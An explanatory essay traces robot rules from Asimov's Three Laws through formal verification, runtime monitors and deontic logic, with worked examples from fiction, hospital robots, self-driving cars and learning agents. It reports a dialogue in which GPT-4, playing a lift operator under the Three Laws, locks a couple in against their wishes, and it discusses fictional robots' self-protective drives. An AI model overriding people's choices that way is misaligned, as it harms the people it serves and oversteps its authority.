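# Robot rules from Asimov's Three Laws to formal verification

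## Asimov's Three Laws and what a machine would need to obey them

The Three Laws of Robotics are rules of conduct that the American writer Isaac Asimov gave to the robots in his science fiction. They are the best-known attempt to set down in ordinary language what a robot must and must not do. Asimov worked them out in 1940 with the magazine editor John W. Campbell, and all three first appeared together in Asimov's *Runaround* (1942). They come to this:

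1. A robot "may not injure a human being", and neither may it, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm".
2. It must carry out the orders that people give it, "except where such orders would conflict with the First Law".
3. It must keep itself in existence, so long as this conflicts with neither of the Laws above.

Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to restate rules like Asimov's so that a machine can check them. A representation is the form in which people give a rule to a machine, such as a logical formula, a numerical limit on speed or, now that AI models can read instructions, an English sentence. Formal verification, the strictest form of this work, means proving mathematically that a system's program, or a model of the system, does what a precise statement requires.

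The First Law is a good test for any representation of rules because it is short but hard to represent. Somebody has to define "injure". The words "through inaction" make the robot responsible for harm it fails to prevent. The exceptions in the other two Laws rank all three, so the machine needs to represent the order of priority among the rules as well as the rules themselves.

### The robot that ran in circles

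*Runaround* takes place on Mercury in 2015. Two engineers, Gregory Powell and Mike Donovan, have come to see about reopening a mining station, and the photo-cell banks that protect them from the sun are failing. They need selenium for repairs, so Donovan sends their one modern robot, SPD 13 or "Speedy", to a selenium pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later, Speedy has not come back. Donovan plots its position on a map and finds that it is circling the pool. When the men ride out on a pair of antique robots to fetch it, Speedy recites scraps of Gilbert and Sullivan at them and bolts, as if drunk.

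Powell works out the cause from the Laws. He explains that each Law sets up a "potential" in the robot's brain, a push of a certain strength. If a person orders a robot into danger, the Third Law pushes it back, but the Second Law normally pushes it forward harder, so it keeps going. Speedy was "as expensive as a battleship", so the manufacturer had strengthened its drive to protect itself, and Donovan had given his order casually, so the push to obey was weak. Carbon monoxide, which eats away at iron, was seeping from the ground near the pool, and the danger grew as Speedy approached. At a certain distance the two pushes were equal, and Speedy circled the pool at that distance.

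Donovan suggests getting the robot unstuck by adding to the danger. They smash jars of oxalic acid behind it, which gives off more carbon monoxide in the heat, and Speedy comes towards them. This shifts the balance for only a few minutes, and Speedy goes back once the gas drifts away. Powell then walks out into the sunlight, too far to return alive on his own, and calls for help. The First Law now overrides the other two, and Speedy carries him into the shade. The men send it to a different pool with orders to get the selenium no matter what, and it returns in forty-two minutes.

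### Ranking and weighing

The Laws are worded as a ranking. A robot that follows the ranking compares two actions under the First Law, considers the Second only if they tie, and considers the Third only if they tie again. No amount of danger to itself can justify disobeying an order. If Speedy had been built this way, it would have walked straight into the gas and fetched the selenium at Donovan's offhand request, perhaps wrecking itself, instead of circling.

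Speedy's brain weighs the strength of the order, *w*, against the strength of the drive for self-protection, *s*, multiplied by *d*(*r*), the danger at a distance *r* from the pool. The robot advances while *w* is greater than *s* × *d*(*r*), retreats while *w* is smaller, and circles the pool where the two are equal. The circle shrinks if the order is more urgent and widens if the drive for self-protection is stronger. The oxalic acid raised *d* for a while, so the circle widened and then closed up again.

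A robot that weighs the Laws is designed differently from one that ranks them, but the two can behave alike for a long time. If the weights are far enough apart, the heavier Law always wins. The First Law works this way in the story, where one of the antique robots, built never to move without a rider, sets off to rescue Powell while he is ordering it to stop. The trouble came when Speedy's makers narrowed the gap between the Second and Third Laws. Asimov went on treating the Laws as adjustable. In "Escape!", as the University of Michigan's *Beyond Asimov* recounts, the robot psychologist Susan Calvin weakens the First Law so that a machine can design a faster-than-light ship whose pilots die, but only temporarily.

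Ranking the laws creates problems too, and Roger Clarke, a consultant on information technology, collected many of them in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993), a two-part article that treats the stories as thought experiments about an engineering design. In "Robbie" a robot snatches a little girl out of the path of a tractor and knocks the breath out of her. If all injuries count equally, both rescuing her and leaving her there break the First Law, and the ranking can't decide between them. Somebody still has to weigh harms against each other within the First Law. Almost everything a robot does also carries some small risk to somebody, so a robot that put the faintest chance of harm above every order would stand still. Two people in equal danger, or two contradictory orders of equal force, can also freeze a robot. Clarke thought it would need to detect the deadlock and then choose arbitrarily.

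A ranking also gives orders the same force no matter who gives them. In "The Bicentennial Man", bullies order a robot to take itself apart. It has to obey, and, as *Scientific American* pointed out, it cannot defend itself without harming them.

Researchers have nevertheless built the ranking. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024), a robot's planner predicts that a person is heading for a dangerous spot and proposes points where the robot could intercept them. A simulator estimates how each option would turn out, and a "governor" program uses Asimov's Laws to rank the options. The researchers called the Laws a test code with "obvious shortcomings", and their cases involved only two or three tasks at a time. *ABHBench* (2026), a test of how AI models choose in dilemmas between humans and androids, drops the order because strict precedence leads to well-known conflicts. It rates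 every option +1, 0 or −1 on harmlessness, on obedience and on self-preservation, and keeps the three ratings separate. This is a sensible way to measure behaviour, but it would not get a robot away from the selenium pool, because a robot has to combine the three ratings to choose one action.

### Words that fail when read literally

Neither design works if the machine misinterprets the words in the laws it ranks or weighs. Clarke found such failures throughout the fiction, and four words account for many of them.

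The word "harm" is hard to define. The mind-reading robot in "Liar!" knows that true answers will hurt people's feelings, so it tells them what they want to hear. Restricting "harm" to bodily injury would let the robot say anything to people, however cruel.

Robots misapply the term "human being" in "That Thou Art Mindful of Him", where they are allowed to judge which people are fit by mind, character and knowledge to give them orders. They disregard shape and conclude that a fellow robot is a human being, and fitter than the rest. A manufacturer could also distort the definition on purpose. Clarke notes that a robot might identify humans by skin colour, height or accent, and could then obey the First Law perfectly while protecting only the people who fit that description.

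The word "order" fails in a more ordinary way. In "Risk", someone tells a robot to pull a bar towards itself "firmly". A robot's firm pull is much stronger than a person's, so the robot bends the bar and ruins a hyperspace experiment.

The First Law's inaction clause causes problems whether it is kept or removed. In "Little Lost Robot", people work under short, fairly harmless doses of gamma radiation, and their robots keep rushing in to rescue them. Officials therefore obtain robots that may not injure anyone but need not prevent harm. Such a robot could drop a heavy weight above a person, knowing it was quick enough to catch it, and then decide not to. Dropping the weight would be harmless if the robot intended to catch it, and failing to catch it would be inaction, which the modified law allows.

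The same clause has also led to a bad decision outside fiction, though only in a conversation. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a dialogue in which GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, played a lift operator under the Three Laws. A deadly virus had put the city under lockdown, and a couple who seemed not to know about it insisted on going to the lobby. GPT-4 responded by shutting the doors and locking them in, which would be false imprisonment. This follows from a literal reading of the First Law, because letting the couple go into danger would allow harm through inaction, and preventing harm takes priority over obeying their request. A single dialogue doesn't show how often models reason like this.

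What a robot can be made to obey also depends on what it can find out, however the rules are worded. In *The Naked Sun*, a person has one robot add a chemical to a glass of milk and another serve it. The drinker dies, though neither robot has knowingly done anything wrong. A character complains that the First Law leaves out the crucial qualification "to its knowledge".

Clarke concluded that nobody can reliably constrain robots with a set of rules, and that Asimov's stories had disproved the idea Asimov started from. This goes further than the evidence, because Asimov's plots needed something to go wrong, and he said himself that the Laws had "just enough ambiguity" to supply them. The stories do show that a few broad English sentences, meant to cover every robot in every situation, will fail, but they don't show whether narrower rules with defined terms would fail too. Clarke himself thought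 that engineering would need "a much more formal approach", though he doubted that any political process would produce something a programmer could use.

### Machine ethics and a dissent

In 1987 the journalist Mitchell Waldrop called in *AI Magazine* for a theory and practice of "machine ethics" in the spirit of Asimov's Laws. Individual projects followed, including a 1994 planning program by Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni that avoided plans with harmful effects. Machine ethics became the name of a field in the autumn of 2005, when AAAI, the main American society for AI research, held a symposium on the subject, chaired by Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen.

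Papers at the 2005 symposium on machine ethics covered topics from a utilitarian household robot to the legal status of machines (AAAI, 2005). One was on Asimov's Laws and another on deontic logic, whose operators for obligation and prohibition can express something like the First Law as a formula. Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, used "The Bicentennial Man" to argue that the Laws are an unsatisfactory basis for machine ethics. The field's founders mostly set out to use logic, but not to implement Asimov's Laws. Bill Hibbard, whose paper the symposium had rejected, complained in *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics* that every paper about implementation used logic except one, which trained a neural network on examples. He wanted reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards, to be included too.

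People who put robots into the field raised a more basic objection. Robin Murphy, a specialist in rescue robots, and David Woods, who studies how people work with automation, published three alternative laws in 2009. Murphy described their origin in *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* (2009), on the website of her rescue-robotics centre, CRASAR. She had been reading a new book on machine morality and had lost patience with Asimov's Laws as a standard for robot ethics: "It was a literary device. Let it go!"

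Murphy and Woods argued that Asimov's First Law treats the robot as responsible for safety, whereas legally a robot is a product, and after an accident people look for whoever built it, set it up or failed to stop it. Their replacement for the First Law therefore applies to humans, who may not deploy a robot unless the whole system of people and machine meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. Their second law replaces obedience with responsiveness. A robot should respond to people according to their roles, which might mean ignoring a hacker or asking for a superior to confirm a request. Their third law would give a robot enough autonomy to protect itself, provided it can smoothly hand control to someone else.

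This puts responsibility where courts would put it anyway. The robot still needs rules, because the people who deploy it have to decide what it does when someone steps in front of it. Murphy and Woods thought, for example, that a robot should return home if it loses its radio signal and stop if it loses its satellite positioning. A machine can detect a lost signal and can stop, but it can't reliably tell when it would "allow a human being to come to harm" or how to prevent that.

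### What it takes to check a rule

Suppose a factory wants its robot arm to slow down near people. An engineer might write the rule "whenever a person is within one metre of the arm, the arm moves no faster than a quarter of a metre per second" (the numbers are invented). This rule is a specification, a precise statement of what a system must and must not do. It contains two predicates, which are basic conditions that are true or false of a situation: "a person is within one metre of the arm" and "the arm moves no faster than a quarter of a metre per second".

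The arm can read its own speed from its motors. The other predicate needs grounding, which means connecting it to sensor data so that the robot can determine whether it holds. A rule can fail at this step without anybody noticing. CRASAR gives an example from Murphy's experience, in which a researcher told the press that a robot met the First Law because it could avoid people. The robot was avoiding heat sources, and people are warm. It would presumably also have avoided a radiator, and been less likely to avoid somebody in a well-insulated coat.

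Some predicates may have no grounding at all. In 1985 Asimov added a Zeroth Law, ranked above the others, that forbids a robot to injure humanity as a whole. As Clarke recounts, a human roboticist in the novel immediately objects that humanity is an abstraction and asks whether the robot can point to it, and the robot's eventual answer relies on telepathy.

Once the terms are defined, engineers can check the rule at two stages. The first is verification, which takes place before use. Engineers build a mathematical model of the arm and its surroundings and try to prove that the rule holds in every case the model allows. In one automatic method, model checking, a program explores every state the model can reach. If the rule can be broken, the program returns a counterexample, a sequence of steps that breaks it. For the factory arm, it would quickly find one in which a person steps inside the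 one-metre line while the arm is at full speed, and the arm breaks the rule during the moment it takes to brake. The English rule didn't account for braking time, so the engineer must either make the arm start braking when the person is further away or allow some braking time in the specification. Any resulting proof still covers only the model, so it doesn't guarantee that the rule will hold for people who walk faster than the model assumes.

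A runtime monitor is a program that checks whether a system is following the rule while the system is in use. It checks the behavior of the actual arm around the actual person, so it can catch a situation that the model left out. But its data cover only what has happened so far, and a report that the arm has just hit somebody comes too late. Engineers therefore also build runtime enforcers, which are monitors that change the robot's action to prevent or correct a violation.

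The First Law makes all of these requirements harder to meet. Designers might replace "injure" with limits on speed, distance and force, but those limits would miss other harms, such as the hurt feelings in "Liar!". "Through inaction" is harder to implement, because no sensor can detect it. The robot needs a model of the world good enough to predict what would happen if it did nothing and what would happen if it stepped in, so that it can compare the two.

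### Four questions and three grades

The same four questions can be put to every representation.

1. **Can it express the rule?** A bare speed limit can stand in for part of "injure", but it has no place for a duty to rescue, or for an order that gives way to a more important rule.
2. **Can a machine check it?** There has to be a procedure that takes the rule and a description of the robot's behaviour and returns a verdict. English did not come with one, and the lift episode shows what can happen when a language model supplies it.
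3. **Can sensors supply its terms?** The robot that avoided heat sources had a rule that was easy to state and to check, and the word "person" in it was connected to the wrong thing.
4. **Is the answer ready in time?** Clarke describes a robot that pauses to find the best way of saving someone while the danger is still approaching. A correct verdict that arrives after the collision is worth nothing to the person in the way.

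A representation may do well on all four in a research paper without ever having governed a machine, so its use on real robots gets a separate grade, with three levels. The highest is for representations adopted in products or standards, where manufacturers rely on them or safety bodies have written them into their requirements. The middle grade is for those that have run on a physical robot that used its own sensing to decide whether the rule applied. The lowest is for those that researchers have shown only in simulation or on paper.

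The condition about sensing matters because a robot can move about a real room while another system senses the room for it. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) describes how Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield put the Three Laws on a small humanoid robot called Nao, adding a layer of software that predicted the consequences of the robot's actions and checked them against the Laws. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016) describes related experiments in which one Nao was the ethical robot and a second Nao played the human. Four overhead cameras tracked reflective beads on both robots' helmets thirty times a second across an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. The ethical robot never had to work out where the human was, or whether the thing in front of it was a human at all. An experiment like this tests the reasoning on a real body, unlike a simulation, but it falls short of the middle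 grade.

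## Deontic logic: obligation, permission and prohibition as operators

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. The Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally published the first system in 1926, but it was seriously flawed because it implied that whatever ought to be the case is the case. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright revived the subject in 1951, and logicians have worked on it ever since.

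The flaw in Mally's logic shows that a logic of rules must allow for rules being broken. In the ordinary logic of necessity, whatever is necessarily true is true, but a robot that ought to keep clear of patients may still run into one. A logic of rules must therefore let "the robot ought not to hit anyone" and "the robot has hit someone" be true together, and it should then help to work out what the robot ought to do next.

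### Standard deontic logic

Most work in the field either builds on standard deontic logic (SDL) or criticises it. SDL adds one operator, O, to ordinary propositional logic. O*p* means "it ought to be that *p*", where *p* is any statement. With ¬ for "not", SDL defines *p* as forbidden if O¬*p* is true and permitted if O¬*p* is false.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) gives two axioms and one rule that are special to SDL (→ means "if … then"):

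- **Distribution:** O(*p* → *q*) → (O*p* → O*q*). If it ought to be that *p* brings *q* with it, and *p* ought to be, then *q* ought to be.
- **No conflicts:** O*p* → ¬O¬*p*. If something ought to be, its opposite is not also something that ought to be.
- **Necessitation:** if logic alone proves *p*, then O*p* holds. This applies only to truths of logic, so nobody can infer that a thing ought to happen from the fact that it does.

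The deontic operators have a simple interpretation in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. For any world, at least one world counts as acceptable, meaning that everything obligatory in the original world is fulfilled in it. A proposition *p* is obligatory (O*p*) if it holds in all the acceptable worlds, permitted if it holds in at least one, and forbidden if it holds in none. The actual world may not be acceptable. If a hospital robot ought to deliver a patient's medicine by eight and delivers it at nine, the actual world is unacceptable, but it is still true that the robot ought to have delivered the medicine by eight.

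SDL has some strange consequences even when nobody breaks a rule. If *p* logically implies *q*, then O*p* implies O*q*. A robot that ought to deliver the medicine therefore also ought to "deliver the medicine or pour it down the sink". Pouring it away would violate the original duty, but a program that checked each obligation separately would mark this second obligation as met. The no-conflict axiom also causes a problem for Clarke's robot, which faces two people in equal danger and can save only one. If it ought to save each of them, its rules contradict each other, and SDL has no solution.

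### Chisholm's paradox in an operating theatre

The best-known problem for SDL concerns contrary-to-duty obligations, duties that apply because another duty has been broken. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm described it in 1963. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) illustrated it with a surgeon called Jones in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*. Let *s* stand for "Jones performs lifesaving surgery" and *t* for "Jones tells the patient that he is going to".

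1. O*s*. Jones ought to operate.
2. O(*s* → *t*). It ought to be that if Jones operates, he tells the patient he is going to.
3. ¬*s* → O¬*t*. If Jones doesn't operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he is going to.
4. ¬*s*. Jones doesn't operate.

All four could easily be true in a real hospital. SDL nevertheless derives a contradiction from them in four steps.

5. O*s* → O*t*, from line 2 by distribution.
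6. O*t*, from lines 1 and 5. Jones ought to tell the patient.
7. O¬*t*, from lines 3 and 4. Jones ought not to tell the patient.
8. ¬O¬*t*, from line 6 by the no-conflict axiom. This contradicts line 7.

The contradiction matters in practice because any statement can be proved from a contradiction in classical logic. A robot that had these four sentences in its memory and looked for a proof before acting could prove that unplugging a ventilator was permissible.

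The contradiction depends on O covering the whole conditional in line 2 but only the second half of the one in line 3. Making the two lines match removes the contradiction but makes one of them redundant. If line 3 becomes O(¬*s* → ¬*t*), it follows from line 1, because Jones operates in every acceptable world and the condition about not operating is never met there. If line 2 becomes *s* → O*t*, it follows from line 4, because a conditional with a false first half is automatically true. Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, applied an automatic theorem prover called Hyper to a version about a thief, in which the possible translations had the same faults.

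Dropping the no-conflict axiom doesn't help much either. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*, Jones would still have a duty to tell the patient and a duty not to, and in systems like SDL one such dilemma makes everything both obligatory and forbidden. Lines 1 and 7 also combine into a duty to operate without telling the patient, which line 2 was meant to rule out.

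### Conditional obligation and its price

A more promising repair adds a separate operator for conditional duties, O(*t*|*s*), which means "given *s*, it ought to be that *t*". The usual interpretation ranks worlds from better to worse instead of sorting them into acceptable and unacceptable. O(*t*|*s*) is true if *t* holds in the best of the worlds where *s* holds. Lines 2 and 3 become O(*t*|*s*) and O(¬*t*|¬*s*). Jones operates and tells the patient in the best worlds overall, and he keeps quiet in the best of the worlds where he doesn't operate. These claims are about different worlds, so they don't conflict.

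The drawback is that neither of them yields an instruction for Jones. He has not operated, and given that he doesn't operate he ought to keep quiet, but we can no longer infer a plain "Jones ought to keep quiet" from these two facts. If we could make that inference without restriction, and could also infer "Jones ought to tell the patient" from "Jones ought to operate" and O(*t*|*s*), the contradiction would return. A robot in Jones's position needs a plain instruction, because it has to do one thing or the other.

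José Carmo and Andrew Jones proposed a restricted version in 2002. A conditional duty becomes an actual duty only while it can still be kept or broken, and only once its condition is fixed, meaning that nothing the people involved still intend to do will change it. Jones would then have an ideal duty to operate and tell the patient, and an actual duty to say nothing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" doesn't seem to have two meanings here, and that it is unclear which kind of duty should guide action. The actual duty is the obvious choice for a robot, but the robot then has to detect when a breach has become fixed. If the operation is due at two o'clock and Jones is not in the building at ten to two, somebody has to decide whether he has failed to operate or is late. Contrary-to-duty paradoxes also arise in conditional deontic logic, where the logicians van der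 Torre and Tan analysed them.

### Who ought to see to it

SDL also doesn't represent who has an obligation. "It ought to be that the patient gets her medicine" doesn't assign the job to the robot, the nurse or the pharmacist. The statement can name the robot, as in "it ought to be that the robot brings the medicine", but it still describes a good state of affairs, which can differ from what the robot ought to do.

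Suppose that a robot carrying medicine reaches a blind corner, where it can either dash round or wait. Somebody on the other side will either stay put or step out. The values of the four outcomes, which are invented, are these:

| | Person stays put | Person steps out |
|---|---|---|
| Robot dashes | 10 | 0 |
| Robot waits | 5 | 5 |

The best outcome is the one in which the robot dashes and nobody steps out. If only the best outcome counts as acceptable, then it ought to be that the robot dashes. But most people would not conclude that the robot ought to dash, since it can't stop the other person from stepping out.

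"Sees to it that" logic, or stit, deals with this by representing choices. Time is modelled as a tree that branches towards the future. Each branching point is a moment, and each complete path through the tree is a history. An action is the set of histories that remain open after the agent takes it. An agent sees to it that *p* if *p* is true in every history that its action leaves open, whatever anybody else does. A stricter, "deliberative" version also requires that *p* was not already inevitable.

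The philosopher John Horty built an account of obligation on this in *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001). Each history has a value. One action dominates another if it turns out at least as well whatever the other agents do, and better in at least one case. An agent ought to see to it that *p* if all its undominated actions guarantee *p*. At the blind corner, dashing is better if the person stays put and waiting is better if the person steps out, so neither action dominates. The robot is obliged to bring about only what both actions guarantee, so it has no duty to dash.

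It has no duty to wait either. Horty's rule does not factor in how likely each outcome is, so dashing remains permissible even if somebody nearly always steps out. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) discusses a smaller oddity, which is that agents in this kind of logic can be obliged to bring about what is inevitable. Every action guarantees that a truth of logic holds, so every robot has a duty to see to it that it holds, although the robot could not fail to do so.

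### Two robots in intensive care

Bringsjord and colleagues chose Horty's logic, in a version that the logician Yuko Murakami had axiomatized, when they proposed a way to build trustworthy robots. Under their proposal, a robot should perform only actions that can be "proved ethically permissible in a human-selected deontic logic". People would choose an ethical code, translate it into formulas and add facts about the robot's workplace, such as the floor plan of a hospital. If the robot's software could not settle a question, the robot would stop and consult them. The researchers preferred proof to testing because a robot that behaves well in a thousand trials may still misbehave in the next one.

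Their example is set in 2020, then fourteen years away. Robots R1 and R2 work overnight in an intensive care unit. R1 looks after patient H1, who is on life support but recovering. R2 looks after H2, who is in fair condition but in great pain, and whose medication is very expensive. R1 could end H1's life support without authorization so that H1's organs can go to five people who would otherwise soon die. R2 could delay H2's medication to save the hospital money.

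There are four candidate codes, named J, J*, O and O*. (This O is only a name and has nothing to do with the operator.)

| Code | What it requires |
|---|---|
| J | R1 ought to see to it that H1's life support ends |
| J* | Everything in J, and R2 ought to see to it that H2's medication is late |
| O | R2 ought to see to it that H2's medication is not late |
| O* | Everything in O, and R1 ought to see to it that H1's life support does not end |

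The four possible outcomes have grades in place of numbers, so that the example doesn't commit anyone to measuring ethics by utility.

| What R1 does | What R2 does | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps life support on | Gives medication on time | +!! (best) |
| Keeps life support on | Delays medication | − |
| Ends life support | Gives medication on time | −! |
| Ends life support | Delays medication | −!! (worst) |

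A human overseer supposes each code in turn and asks the theorem prover whether the best outcome follows. For O* the proof runs like this:

1. Suppose that O* is in force.
2. O* includes O, so R2 ought to see to it that the medication is not late.
3. O* also requires R1 to see to it that life support does not end.
4. Both robots meet these obligations, by assumption.
5. R1 therefore keeps the life support on and R2 gives the medication on time, and the grade is +!!.

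No such proof exists for the codes other than O*, the only one that secures the best outcome. Under O, R2 behaves well, but nothing stops R1 from ending the life support. Under J, R1 ends it, and the outcome is bad or worst depending on what R2 does. Under J*, both robots do harm.

The proof depends heavily on step 4, which assumes that the robots fulfil any "stringent" obligation, meaning one that they are obliged to have. The proof treats their duties under O* as stringent, so it shows that O* is the right code to install in robots that reliably follow their code. Showing that R1's software would keep the ventilator running needs a separate proof about the software. The researchers had implemented the reasoning in a theorem prover, without a physical robot.

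### The First Law as a formula

Asimov's Laws appear at the start of the 2006 paper as a sample code, but the hospital robots don't use them. In a note, Bringsjord and colleagues explained that the Laws need a more expressive logic than the one they had described, and gave "the sort of formalization required" for the First Law alone. Writing ⊖ₓ for "*x* ought to see to it that", it is:

∀*x* ∀*y* ∀*p* ((Robot(*x*) ∧ Human(*y*)) → (Injurious(*p*, *y*) → ⊖ₓ¬*p*))

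In English, for every robot *x*, every human *y* and every state of affairs *p*, if *p* is injurious to *y*, then *x* ought to see to it that *p* does not happen. This formula needs the extra expressive power because it generalises over all robots, all people and everything that might happen to them, whereas the hospital example names two robots and two actions.

The formula has a term for injury but none for "through inaction". If *p* stands only for things the robot might do, such as striking a patient, the formula covers injury but not inaction. If *p* ranges over every state of affairs, the formula requires far more than Asimov did, because each robot would have to guarantee that nobody is ever injured by anything. Horty's logic can't accommodate such a duty, because in it an agent ought to do only what its undominated actions guarantee, and no robot can guarantee the safety of people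 on another continent.

Stit logic can express the missing "through inaction" clause. It treats standing still as one of the robot's actions, with its own set of histories, so it can describe refraining. An agent refrains from doing something when it deliberately sees to it that it doesn't do it. The clause could then become a duty not to refrain from preventing harm. Under these definitions, the robot fulfills that duty when it either prevents the harm or has no action that would prevent it, which is close to what Asimov's English seems to require.

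This also closes the loophole of the dropped weight in "Little Lost Robot". While the robot can still catch the weight, not catching it guarantees the injury and catching it doesn't. Under the stit definition, the robot therefore deliberately sees to the injury if it doesn't catch the weight, which a rule against injuring people already forbids. The definition is less helpful when rescue is uncertain. A robot with a 90% chance of pulling somebody clear can't guarantee the rescue, so strictly it has no action that prevents the harm and therefore no duty to try.

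The predicate "Injurious" remains undefined throughout, and the formula has no place for the ranking among the Laws.

### From a theorem prover to a motorway

Furbach and colleagues returned to the hospital example in 2014, again without a robot. They translated it into SDL, because they considered the 2006 logic not essentially different, and then into a form that standard theorem provers accept. They asked whether O* could be in force while some acceptable world lacked the best outcome. The theorem prover Hyper proved that it could not, and that none of the other three codes was enough to guarantee that outcome. Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2015), in *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics*, reported that this took 2.596 seconds, against 2.548 seconds for a rival program, Pellet. The translation made the proof easier to automate but changed its meaning. In SDL, the proof shows that the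 best outcome occurs in every acceptable world, so it doesn't need to assume that the robots obey, but it also doesn't predict what they will do.

Work on self-driving cars brought deontic logic closer to real machines. In *Algorithmic Ethics*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) used Horty's logic, under the name Dominance Act Utilitarianism, to examine Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for self-driving cars from Intel's Mobileye division. The rules include "do not hit someone from behind" and "right-of-way is given, not taken".

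Writing the rules as formulas exposed problems that were hard to see in English. A natural translation of the right-of-way rule is that a car ought to see to it that it never proceeds unless everyone else has given way. If the car is sliding on a wet road and can't stop, it can satisfy this only by making everyone else give way, so the formula obliges it to do so. The researchers changed the formula to "if the car has not been given the right of way, it does not proceed". They also found a problem with the rules themselves. Mobileye's proposal makes a car responsible only for accidents between itself and another car, so it need not refrain from helping to cause an accident between two others, for instance by braking repeatedly until the car behind is hit. In stit logic, refraining from refraining is the same as doing, so on this translation the rules allow a car to bring about accidents between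 other cars.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas then wrote a model checker for obligations and applied it to a published controller for joining, following and leaving a motorway. The controller was a diagram of states and actions with a value on each step, and there was no physical car. For each action available at the start, the program works out the best and worst values that could follow. It discards any action whose best result is worse than another action's worst, then checks whether all the remaining actions guarantee the statement in question. If they do, the car has the obligation, but it won't necessarily fulfil it.

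The car had an obligation to avoid collisions only in the state where it had given up trying to enter the motorway. In every other state another driver could hit it, so it couldn't guarantee that it would avoid a collision. The obligation failed even on the condition that no collision ever happens, because avoiding one still depended on both drivers. When the researchers added a second car to the model and gave a high value to yielding, the first car acquired a duty not to collide at the next step. When they changed the values to favour not yielding, it lost that duty and gained permission to drive aggressively.

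This is almost the reverse of Asimov's approach. His Laws are supposed to determine what the robot values, whereas this program starts with the values and calculates which laws follow from them. The method is therefore useful for inspecting a machine that already pursues a numerical goal, but it can't be used to decide which values the machine should have. A duty not to hit people is also much weaker than the First Law if an engineer can remove it by adjusting a number.

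### Robots that learn

Horty's neglect of probabilities is a serious limitation for machines that learn by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that brings as much numerical reward as possible on average. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) therefore compares actions by their expected value. At the blind corner, if there is a 10% chance that somebody steps out, dashing is worth 9 on average and waiting is worth 5, so the robot ought to dash. At 60%, dashing is worth 4, so the robot ought to wait. If a collision counts as −1,000 instead of 0, the robot ought to wait in both cases.

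Their main example was a simulated drone carrying hazardous biological material to a hospital in high wind. The drone moved as intended only 70% of the time, and its rewards favoured the shortest route, which passed a playground. The designers added an obligation to avoid the playground with a probability of at least 0.75, which still allowed up to one flight in four to cross it. A search procedure adjusted the drone's policy towards the obligation whenever the probability fell below 0.75, and towards higher reward otherwise. The expected reward fell from 142 to nearly 120, and the probability of avoiding the playground settled around 0.75. Here the obligation came from the designers and overrode the rewards, which is nearer to Asimov's idea. The researchers noted that a real threshold should come from a risk analysis.

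In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) built the obligation into the learning procedure. Their algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies the obligation, and at each step it considers only changes that keep the probability of satisfying it high enough. They proved that the algorithm reaches a policy that no single change can improve, though a better one may exist. On a simulated grid, where a robot had to avoid a hazard until it reached a goal, the algorithm found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs.

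They also pointed out a circularity. In stit logic, an agent ought to bring about whatever its most valuable actions guarantee. Some rules about the order of events may not correspond to any step-by-step reward, in which case designers would need a logical formula to determine which histories are valuable. The obligation would then be derived from values that were themselves derived from a statement of the obligation, so there would be little reason to mention values at all.

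Researchers were still working on the foundations of deontic logic in 2026. *Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026) adds obligations to the situation calculus, a logic for describing how actions change the world, so that an action can create a duty. Asimov's Second Law needs something like this, because an order is an action that creates a duty to obey. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) cites Chisholm's article alongside work on defeasible deontic logic, in which rules can have exceptions. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) notes that deontic logic classifies an action as permitted, forbidden or obligatory, while a motor controller needs continuous quantities. It proposes turning each rule into a number that measures how well the machine is complying.

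None of the experiments from the 2006 hospital to the 2025 grid used a physical robot. The Rensselaer laboratory owns several Nao humanoids, but the diagram in *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* that places a later, richer deontic logic above the Nao's ordinary software shows only a design. On this evidence, deontic logic gets the lowest of the three grades for use on real robots.

### Should a robot do only what it can prove permissible?

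The 2006 proposal is attractive because it makes the robot cautious by default. The robot doesn't take an action it can't justify. Bringsjord and colleagues raised several difficulties themselves, and the later work shows how serious these are.

A prover may take too long to find a proof, or never finish. The hospital example uses a decidable logic, so some procedure always finishes with a yes or a no. Full first-order logic, which allows "every robot" and "every human", is undecidable. A prover will eventually find a proof if there is one, but it may search forever if there isn't. Bringsjord and colleagues replied that a code for a particular workplace would probably need no more than four million formulas, and that provers could already handle sets of that size quickly. But the number of formulas is a poor guide to how long a proof will take. Hyper took over two and a half seconds for two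 robots with one choice each. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's 2024 model checker took 21 to 25 seconds to check an obligation on a simulated cart balancing a pole, with 50,000 states, which is longer than a real pole would take to fall.

While R2 stands in the ward looking for a proof that it may give the painkiller, it delays the painkiller, which O* forbids. A robot that treats "not yet proved permissible" as "forbidden" will therefore break any rule that requires it to act before it finds a proof. The proposal works much better if engineers do the proving before the robot enters the ward, when they have no deadline and can also require a justification for standing still. Most of the later research checks or adjusts policies at this stage.

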